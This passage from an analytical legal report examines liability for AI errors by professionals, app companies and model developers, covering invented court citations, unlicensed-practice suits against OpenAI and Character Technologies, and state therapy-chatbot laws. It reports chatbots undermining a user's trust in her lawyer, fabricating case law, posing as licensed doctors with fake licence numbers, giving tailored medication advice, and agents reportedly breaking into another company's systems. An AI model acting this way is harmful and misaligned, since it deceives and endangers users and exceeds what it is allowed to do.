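These decisions are somewhat reassuring for developers. Plaintiffs often lost because they could show that the software had erred but not which design flaw was responsible, and identifying the flaw is even harder with a foundation model. The *Sampson* clause also gives developers a reason to write "the physician decides" into every contract. But Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to vary with the contract and the state, so a developer that sells nationwide cannot count on the same result everywhere. They also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so courts could apply a ruling about a pump to a chatbot.

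Fifty-one decisions are a small sample, few of them concern AI, and settled cases leave no opinion to study. The decisions are better evidence of which arguments courts accept than of how often developers pay.

### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who files an invented case is likely to be caught sooner than a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, because the judge and the opposing lawyer can look the case up. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. The American Bar Association, which writes the model conduct rules that most states adapt, applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under that opinion, lawyers must protect client confidences, check a tool's output and understand the tool well enough to use it competently.

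According to the ABA's opinion, how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted in a guide for law firms by Vaquill, 2026, a company that sells legal data). A lawyer cannot satisfy the duty by buying a reputable product. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The filing cited only real cases but contained some invented quotations. The Sixth Circuit denied the lawyer's fee and referred him for discipline.

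Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

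Penalties vary widely. In October, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Lawyers who hide the problem face harsher penalties. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

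The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 logged in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but a count of invented citations is a poor measure of mistakes that leave the citations intact. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge may never notice these errors, and the client can lose the case because of them.

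Sanctions also do little for the client, because fines go to the court and fee awards go to the opponent. To recover her loss, the client must sue for malpractice and generally prove that she would have won the original case with competent help. If a careless brief lost her a $200,000 claim that would have failed anyway, she cannot recover the $200,000.

A client who wins a malpractice case may still not collect the damages. On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases and neglected other clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including $625,000 to two former clients in a malpractice case that did not involve AI. By her disciplinary hearing in March she had paid none of it, not even the first $250 instalment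 of her $7,500 federal penalty for the invented cases.

### Hospitals and law firms

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the hospital or law firm often pays when a doctor or lawyer misuses AI. The rule does not automatically cover independent contractors, and many American doctors are contractors at the hospitals where they work. Courts may still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was its employee. The clinician in the therapy-app case is also a contractor, so the user may have trouble making the app company pay for their mistakes.

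An organisation can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing a poor tool or failing to maintain it. FSMB recommends that whoever selects an AI tool train physicians to use it, give them reports on its performance and review it regularly. Hospitals also usually decide how the work is organised. The mock-juror results suggest that a hospital makes its radiologists easier to sue if it tells them to save time by reading each scan only once, after the AI.

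Law firms have a comparable duty to supervise. Opinion 512 requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, and partners cannot blame a junior colleague or the software for a filing they signed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a judge in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners, whose filing contained fake citations, to pay a combined $59,500 to the law firm that discovered them.

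Judges sometimes penalize lawyers on the same case differently. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI citation errors but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

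### Whether professionals should carry the loss

There is a good case for leaving liability with professionals. A doctor can examine the patient, ask questions the chatbot didn't and reject its advice. She usually carries malpractice insurance, and a board can take away her licence. Similar reasoning supports the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Some doctors would also stop checking the software if they could blame it for mistakes.

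However, a professional cannot inspect the model. FSMB expects physicians to know about a tool's design and training data, but developers of foundation models disclose little about either. FSMB partly allows for this by asking only for a "reasonable interpretation" of how an opaque system reached its output. Physicians may also have had no say in buying the tool. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) complained that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

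Defenders of professional liability can reply that negligence law does not require anyone to find a flaw that reasonable care would not reveal. A doctor who reasonably relied on a tool with such a flaw should therefore win a malpractice suit, at least if jurors apply the standard as written. The patient would then bear the loss unless she could recover from the hospital or the developer.

Another reply is that buyers can demand better terms. Mello and Guha argued in 2024 that developers were competing hard for hospital contracts, so hospitals could insist that developers share information about their models and pay for errors in the output. A large hospital may manage this, but a therapist in private practice who accepts standard terms cannot. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would encourage developers to disclose information about their models by protecting those that do from some lawsuits.

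The argument for professional liability is strongest when the professional can easily check the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, so it makes sense to hold her responsible for an invented one, whichever company's model produced it. The argument is much weaker for a diagnosis, where checking may mean repeating most of the work the tool was supposed to save, and experiments show that expert review sometimes makes a good draft worse. Some tools now leave the doctor out altogether, and the Federation of State Medical Boards has asked a workgroup to recommend how boards should regulate AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision (FSMB, 2026).

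In the therapy-app case, the clinician should be liable only if the chat reached her in time and a competent clinician would have acted on it. If the filter never flagged the chat, she had nothing to review, and the user will have to seek compensation from the app company or the developer.

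## Laws against practising law without a licence

Only a professional can be sued for malpractice. When a chatbot gives legal advice that no lawyer has seen, the person it harms needs a different claim, and one option is to argue that the company practised law without a licence. Companies that sell legal software have faced such claims since the 1990s.

### What counts as legal practice

States define legal practice broadly. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition, which Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI, includes preparing court papers, drafting legal documents and giving clients advice on anything connected with the law. Courts have struggled to turn such definitions into a test. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article on legal ethics, quotes a leading restatement of the law on lawyers, according to which many courts refuse to define legal practice comprehensively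 and instead decide each case on its facts.

Courts most often distinguish between publishing general legal information and applying the law to one person's situation. If a tenant's heating fails, a website that publishes the state's rules on repairs gives her information, while one that processes her lease and tells her she may withhold $400 from next month's rent gives her advice. Similarly, typing a customer's answers into a form is clerical work, but choosing the form for her may be legal practice.

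Chatbots easily cross the line into practising law, because users supply their own facts and ask what to do about them. Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that a system crosses it when it goes from comparing information to reaching "a tailored legal conclusion" about one user's situation. He wants developers to make their systems refuse at that point. A tenant, for example, would get the rules on repairs but no answer about her $400.

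### Legal software in court

In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas. The program, made by Parsons Technology, asked users questions, chose forms based on their replies and produced customised documents, according to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc.* The judge banned it even though it displayed a disclaimer.

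Within months, the Texas legislature amended the law so that the practice of law does not include designing or selling software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

A chatbot company in Texas could rely on this exemption if it displays the disclaimer prominently, but the protection may be incomplete. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*, lets courts decide that services it does not list are legal practice, and an opponent could argue that answering a particular tenant's question is a service rather than the sale of software. The exemption also does not address negligence.

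California law was stricter in *In re Reynoso*. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers and was advertised as "an expert system" that "knows the law". He typed in his debts, income and property. The software determined where each item belonged in the papers and which exemptions he would claim to protect his property. It also inserted a statement, which he signed under penalty of perjury, that he had prepared the papers himself and that nobody had given him legal advice. A bankruptcy trustee noticed errors, questioned him and learned about the website.

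In *In Re Jayson Reynoso*, Fletcher (2007) held for the Ninth Circuit that the company behind the site had practised law without a licence. She relied on several features together. The company advertised legal expertise, its software made choices for the customer instead of copying his answers into boxes, and its counsel was "personalized — albeit automated". She reached this conclusion even though Reynoso had entered the data and printed the forms himself. The bankruptcy court had fined the company, ordered it to refund a year's fees to customers in northern California and barred it from preparing petitions there. However, the court imposed the fines under a bankruptcy statute that regulates people who prepare petitions, not under the licensing law.

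*Reynoso* is probably the most useful precedent for someone suing a chatbot company, but Fletcher expressly left open whether "software alone" could practise law. The company in *Reynoso* lost partly because of its marketing, so a developer that advertises a general assistant and warns users to consult a lawyer has a better defence than one that advertises a robot lawyer, even if their products give the same answers.

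*Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019) recounts suits in North Carolina, Missouri and California against LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. In the Missouri class action, customers answered a branching questionnaire and LegalZoom employees reviewed the results, according to Lexplug's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*. In August 2011 the judge refused to throw out the main claim. She accepted that a company may sell blank forms but thought LegalZoom had gone further by preparing documents for its customers, largely because of what its employees did. The parties settled before trial. On that reasoning, a company that adds human review may look more like a law firm than one that leaves everything to the software, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid human review.

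North Carolina found a better compromise. LegalZoom and the state bar settled in 2015, and the legislature passed a statute on interactive document software in 2016. A provider must have a lawyer licensed in the state review each template and must tell customers that the forms are no substitute for a lawyer. It may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover. Texas requires only a disclaimer, so a North Carolina customer with a defective will is in a much stronger position. But the North Carolina statute depends on a lawyer being able to read every template in advance, which nobody can do for a chatbot's answers.

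The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, pursued DoNotPay over its advertising and avoided the question of what counts as practising law. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under the order that the FTC finalised in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a professional. A company that made no such claims could give the same advice without breaking the FTC's rule against deceptive advertising.

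### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first major test of these laws against a foundation-model developer came from a user's legal opponent. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and had disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer approved her claim in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, then settled in January 2024. She released the insurer from all claims over her policy, received a payment and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again.

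A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT responded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that second thoughts "are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

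By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer. The complaint against OpenAI attributes a remarkable number of documents to ChatGPT:

| Lawsuit | Filings that the complaint counts |
|---|---|
| First, after the motion to reopen | 21 motions, 1 subpoena, 8 notices and statements |
| Second, from March 2025 to March 2026 | 44 motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests |
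| Second, separate requests that the court accept facts as established | 14 |

That makes 88, or 87 if a docket entry that the complaint lists twice is counted once. Some press reports give much lower numbers because they count only part of the litigation. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave a summary and the same false citation.

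The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI but not Dela Torre in Chicago on 4 March 2026, making three claims. It wants about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and court orders to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

The first is tortious interference with a contract. The insurer must prove that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it without justification, and that the breach caused a loss. Knowledge is difficult to prove because she told the chatbot about the settlement, and the insurer does not allege that an OpenAI employee discussed it with her. Inducement is also difficult to prove because she had written to her lawyer about reopening the case four days before she consulted ChatGPT, and the complaint itself describes the chatbot as having "encouraged and reinforced" her desire to do so.

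The second claim is abuse of process, which means using court procedures for a purpose they were not meant to serve. The insurer argues that Dela Torre filed her motions to take revenge and that OpenAI helped her. It points out that she had no legal training and had reported problems with her hands, and argues that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's help plausibly explains the number of filings, but the insurer also has to connect OpenAI to her motive. The same drafting help would have been harmless if given to someone with a genuine case.

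The third claim, unlicensed practice of law, looks strong on the facts. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, writes that the case would be "open-and-shut" if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. ChatGPT allegedly assessed her lawyer's advice, chose legal grounds and drafted the motion, which goes well beyond what the bankruptcy software did for Reynoso.

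In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI further argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

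The insurer replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Kalish reports that the insurer also cited academic work on AI agents that persist and adapt as if they had intentions, and OpenAI's account of an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI responds that persistence does not prove that a model desired an outcome.

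Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a law dictionary can help someone in court without giving legal advice. But telling a user that her lawyer is manipulating her goes beyond what a dictionary does. The insurer's argument about monitoring is weaker than it sounds, because automatically scanning for policy violations is very different from knowing about one woman's settlement and wanting her to break it.

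Illinois has two laws on unlicensed practice. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence, and a 1917 act prohibits corporations from providing legal services. Oddly, the insurer relied only on the Attorney Act, although Kalish calls the 1917 act "the obvious fit". OpenAI can therefore argue that ChatGPT is not a person. Under the 1917 act, the question would be whether OpenAI, which is plainly a corporation, had provided legal services through its software. If the judge dismissed the claim because ChatGPT is not a person, the insurer could ask to amend its complaint.

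The motion was still pending in October 2026. A dismissal might not settle whether a chatbot's developer can practise law, because the court could reject the claims for lack of intent or because the insurer chose the wrong statute.

### When an app company uses another company's model

OpenAI both makes the model behind ChatGPT and sells the service, so the Illinois court does not have to choose between developer and app company. Most legal apps do raise that question. For example, the tenant might use an eviction-defence app that runs on a developer's model through an API and wrongly tells her to withhold rent.

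The app company is more likely than the model developer to have practised law. It advertised legal help, wrote the system prompt and charged the tenant for the answer, much as the bankruptcy site did with Reynoso. It cannot easily defend itself by saying that another company's model produced the words. The bankruptcy site lost because of the service it offered Reynoso, and nothing in the opinion suggests that buying the software from a supplier would have changed the result.

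The tenant could argue that the developer supplied the legal reasoning. The Illinois statute covers anyone who offers legal services "either directly or indirectly", and a developer that markets its model for legal work would be more exposed than one that sells a general tool. Still, a developer that never dealt with the tenant and did not choose the app's purpose looks more like a publisher of legal reference books than like a lawyer. The developer's defence is stronger if its usage policy required a lawyer's review and the app company omitted it.

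A court could also decide that nobody practised law. Under OpenAI's theory, the tenant represented herself using a tool. But this theory would excuse every automated service, including the one in *Reynoso*, as long as no employee handled the document. The Missouri judge's emphasis on LegalZoom's employees gives the theory some support. The question is unsettled, and the most defensible approach is to look at who offered the service to the public and what they promised.

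### Who may sue, and what a breach proves

Licensing laws mostly give enforcement power to public bodies. In Texas, a committee appointed by the state supreme court investigates complaints of unlicensed practice and can ask a court to stop it, according to *The Unauthorized Practice of Law in Texas*, by the Paralegal Division of the State Bar of Texas. The Illinois Attorney Act treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court. Contempt punishes the offender but does not by itself compensate anyone, so a private plaintiff has to persuade the court that the statute also lets her sue for damages.

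A plaintiff must also show a loss. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued DoNotPay in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that it lost clients or other business because of DoNotPay. The insurer in the OpenAI case can cite its legal bills as a loss. But licensing laws exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent advisers, and the insurer was never a client. Its argument is stronger if the court accepts that these laws also protect the courts from incompetent filings. A New York bill would give users a right to sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

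For an injured client, negligence is often the more promising claim. A breach of the licensing law may help her prove negligence, but is seldom enough on its own. Some courts treat the violation of a safety statute as conclusive proof of carelessness, while others, including those in Illinois, treat it as evidence that the defendant can rebut. Either way, the violation must have caused the harm. If the app gave the tenant the same advice a competent lawyer would have given, the company's lack of a licence did not harm her. New York's highest court applied similar reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), holding that an unlicensed practitioner's lack of a licence did not show that the treatment had been careless.

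A California case shows how the claims can work together. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary who was not a lawyer drafted a will that left everything to the dying man's sister. The notary failed to have it properly witnessed, so she inherited only an eighth of the estate. The California Supreme Court let her recover the rest from him in negligence. Because of that mistake, she did not need the licensing law to prove carelessness, but the court also cited his unlicensed practice as a reason not to shield him from liability. A client with an invalid will from an app could make the same argument, but would first have to identify what the company did carelessly.

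### Consumer protection and access to justice

The arguments about chatbots closely resemble those made in Texas in 1999 over exempting legal self-help software from the definition of practising law. Supporters said that lawyers cost too much for simple problems, that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials and that a ban would violate free speech, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999). Opponents warned that "cyber lawyers" would assess a user's facts and give opinions. They added that a client can complain to the bar about an incompetent lawyer but has nowhere to turn when software is wrong.

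The opponents' description fits current chatbots much better than it fitted Quicken Family Lawyer. The claim about missing complaints is also less convincing now, since people representing themselves account for most of the court decisions on invented citations. But people still need cheap legal help. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that people without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Two studies that Kalish cites found that more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves contained writing flagged as AI-generated.

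Dela Torre had a lawyer who gave her the right answer, but the chatbot talked her out of accepting it. Her case therefore does not really support Kahana's view of her as someone who turned to the only legal help she could get. The tenant with no heating is a better example, because her realistic alternative to an app may be no advice at all. A law that stopped both services would protect Dela Torre but harm the tenant.

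Some courts offer automated help of their own. The federal court for northern New York has a chatbot that guides people through its procedures, and Pierga describes a similar project in Alaska. These tools can explain which form to file and when, but a court cannot advise one side on how to win.

Other jurisdictions authorise companies to go further. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox that lets companies that are not law firms sell legal services under supervision. These companies report complaints and harm to the regulator. The permitted services included software that works without a lawyer's involvement, a category the court considered among the riskiest. In 2021 Arizona let people who are not lawyers own law firms, provided that the firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. Such permission protects a company from a charge of unlicensed practice, but the company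 can still be liable for careless advice.

Lawyers have a narrower monopoly in England and Wales, where only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation and anyone may give general legal advice. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The system needs the client's approval before each step and may not suggest case law, because the risk of invented citations is high. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance, so a client who loses a good claim because of the system's mistake can complain to the regulator and seek compensation from an insured firm.

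## Laws against practising medicine or therapy without a licence

States also reserve medicine and psychotherapy for licence holders. In these fields, pressure on AI companies has come mostly from governments. Pennsylvania's medical board has sued a chatbot company under a decades-old statute, and several legislatures have passed laws specifically for therapy chatbots.

### What medical practice acts forbid

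Every US state has a medical practice act, a statute that defines medicine and restricts who may practise it. Pennsylvania's act defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, with or without drugs, but excludes healing "by spiritual means or prayer", as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. Read literally, this definition would cover a personal trainer's work, so the act's list of prohibited conduct is more useful. It bars anyone who is not a doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title such as "physician", or otherwise presenting themselves as authorised to practise.

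Most of that list concerns what a person claims. A state can therefore win against a chatbot company without showing that the chatbot gave medical advice, let alone bad advice. If the chatbot claims no credentials, the state has to show that its conduct meets the definition of practice, and information is as hard to distinguish from advice in medicine as it is in law. Cooley expects regulators to treat generic tips on managing stress differently from asking about symptoms, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment.

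The Pennsylvania act also lets the medical board ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without showing that anyone "is individually injured". A private plaintiff has to prove a loss, which the law firm that sued DoNotPay failed to do. The board does not have to because licensing is meant to keep unqualified people away from patients before anyone gets hurt. Pennsylvania's highest court similarly reasoned in *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel* (1947), a case about unlicensed taxis, that when the legislature makes conduct unlawful, courts should treat it as harmful to the public.

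### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users create chatbot characters and talk to characters other users have made. It has more than 20 million monthly users. Its owner, Character Technologies, runs the app and the underlying model, so it is both developer and deployer.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she answered that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had trained at Imperial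 College London and practised for seven years. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

In its petition, filed on 1 May 2026, the board makes a single claim, that the company practised medicine unlawfully by "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor. Because this wording accuses Character Technologies, a legal person, of practising medicine, it avoids the problem Nippon Life faced in Illinois, where OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person. But the board still has to persuade the court that a company holds itself out as a doctor when a character on its platform does so, and Dechert (2026), another law firm, says a user created Emilie.

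The company says that its characters are fictional, that people use them for entertainment and role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Dechert, the legal argument is that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably rely on it. That would be a good defence to a claim for damages, where reliance is usually part of proving causation, but it is weaker here because the statute prohibits the false claim itself and the board does not have to show that anyone was harmed. A court may accept that most characters, like an actor playing a surgeon, are not practising medicine. The comparison fits less well when a user asks a character whether it is licensed in a particular state and it gives a licence number.

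Cooley warns that disclaimers can also backfire, because a regulator may use them as evidence that the company knew the law. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expects the company to invoke Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The board wants a cease-and-desist order and, in the meantime, a preliminary injunction. It does not ask for damages, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). If the board proves its case, the judge has little discretion, because under the act the court "shall enjoin" the unlawful practice until the defendant obtains a licence. No court had ruled on the claim by late July, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

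Even if the lawsuit fully succeeded, the advice might change little. The company could comply by training its model to deny having a licence, and Emilie could continue to discuss depression while identifying itself as a machine. Users already hurt would get nothing from the order, though they could cite the ruling in their own lawsuits.

Other companies have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that Spotlight PA, a local newsroom, tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter picked a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description that would produce one, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. The reporter had set out to find doctors, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users encounter a false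 credential. But half of the products failed to block a claim that is always false, and such a claim is much easier to block than a bad diagnosis.

Free speech is another possible defence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, recently upheld a rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult with patients there by video. It held that the rule belongs to a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and does not trigger the strictest First Amendment review, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. The ruling helps the board, but the board's case is in a state court, which does not have to follow the Third Circuit.

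### Therapy-chatbot laws in seven states

Licensing boards have to stretch old statutes to cover chatbots, and some legislatures have written new ones. On 10 November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these states' laws prohibit the service, some prohibit claiming to offer it, and most also restrict what therapists may do with AI, so "ban" describes them only loosely.

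Several other states have copied Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed on 4 August 2025. Under the act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts them. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act applies beyond AI because it binds any "individual, corporation, or entity". It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Fines can reach $10,000.

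Nevada's law focuses on how companies present their products. According to Fortune (2025), both states ban products that "claim to provide mental health treatment". Nevada also regulates schools. According to Quartz (2026), school staff may use AI for scheduling and tidying notes but may not ask it whether a student is in crisis. A violation can cost $15,000.

| State | In force | Rule for companies | Rule for licensed professionals |
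|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | May not offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | AI for administrative and supplementary work only |
| Nevada | 2025 | May not claim that a product provides mental health treatment | AI for paperwork, which they must check |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | May not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them; approved research is exempt | May use AI that meets federal health-privacy rules if they review and approve the services |
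| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | May not advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | The same ban, if they deploy such a system |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | May not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | AI for administrative and supplementary work only |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | May not market a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist or imply that health-privacy law protects the chats | As in Maine, with written consent before AI records a session |
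| Rhode Island | January 2027 | May not provide AI therapy | Since June 2026, written notice and consent before AI assists with a recorded session |

Digital Health Insights (2026) dates Rhode Island's ban to January 2027, and Manatt Health dates the state's consent rule for therapists to 22 June 2026.

App companies are the obvious targets of all seven laws. On a natural reading, a developer that only supplies a model through an API does not offer therapy to the public, so most of these laws would apply to it only if it sold or advertised therapy itself. Tennessee's law covers anyone who "develops or deploys" the system, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Even there, the developer must have made the forbidden claim. A developer that describes its model as a general assistant probably does not break any of these laws.

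Maine treats a breach as an unfair trade practice, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). The state's general law on such practices lets some consumers sue over lost money or property, so users may have a claim. In Illinois and Nevada, fines go to the state. Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by an AI system.

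If the company in the therapy-app case had sold its app in Illinois, it would have broken the law, because a clinician who reads only flagged chats does not conduct the therapy. A $10,000 fine is tiny next to the user's $2 million loss, so the law helps her mainly if she can use the violation as evidence of negligence. Causation is less of a problem than in *Brown v. Shyne*, because the company would have to argue that its service would have been just as dangerous with a therapist conducting every session, which is hard to believe.

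Maine and Colorado forbid licensed professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. A licensing board might decide that app users are a clinician's clients if she reviews their chats. A cautious clinician would therefore turn down the reviewing work, which could leave the company with no human reviewer unless it stopped selling the app in those states.

### Laws against implying a licence

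California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's ban on posing as a licensed health professional to AI systems (mentioned in an article posted by the Ohio House of Representatives). It applies to companies that develop or deploy a system, and the professional boards enforce it. The law covers the system's behaviour as well as its advertising, so what a character like Emilie said in the chat would violate it even if the company's marketing complied.

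Of the laws discussed here, AB 489 gives developers the clearest reason to act. A developer can train its model not to claim a licence and can easily test for failures, since the correct answer is always the same. However, the law does not address a chatbot that discloses that it is software and then gives dangerous advice.

Delaware similarly forbids a "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", to practise medicine, or to receive a licence to do so, according to Cooley. New York's pending chatbot bill would stop operators from escaping liability merely by disclosing that the user is talking to a machine, but the amended version would no longer let users sue.

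### Suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Several people who say they were harmed have sued OpenAI in California, and each accuses it of practising medicine without a licence. No court has established the facts.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs), and that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety. The chatbot often mixed its advice with spiritual guidance, according to the summary of his complaint in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

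In another case, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. She died in 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A third plaintiff says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, and that a crisis followed, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

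The epilepsy case seems to offer the strongest argument that the AI practised medicine. A schedule for tapering one patient's drug is close to a prescription and hard to describe as general information. It is also the sort of tailored advice that OpenAI's policy forbids its business customers to offer without a licensed professional. The parents could cite that policy as evidence that OpenAI understood the danger. They would still have to prove that their daughter followed the schedule and that it caused her death.

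Winters has a harder case on causation. He must show that he would have gone to a doctor if ChatGPT had not reassured him, and that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm. If the chats contain his symptoms and the replies, he will have better evidence of what ChatGPT told him than most patients have of what a doctor told them.

Plaintiffs have two reasons to plead unlicensed practice even though negligence covers the same conduct. California presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent, although the defendant can rebut the presumption. Alleging unlicensed practice also undercuts OpenAI's position that it only provides information.

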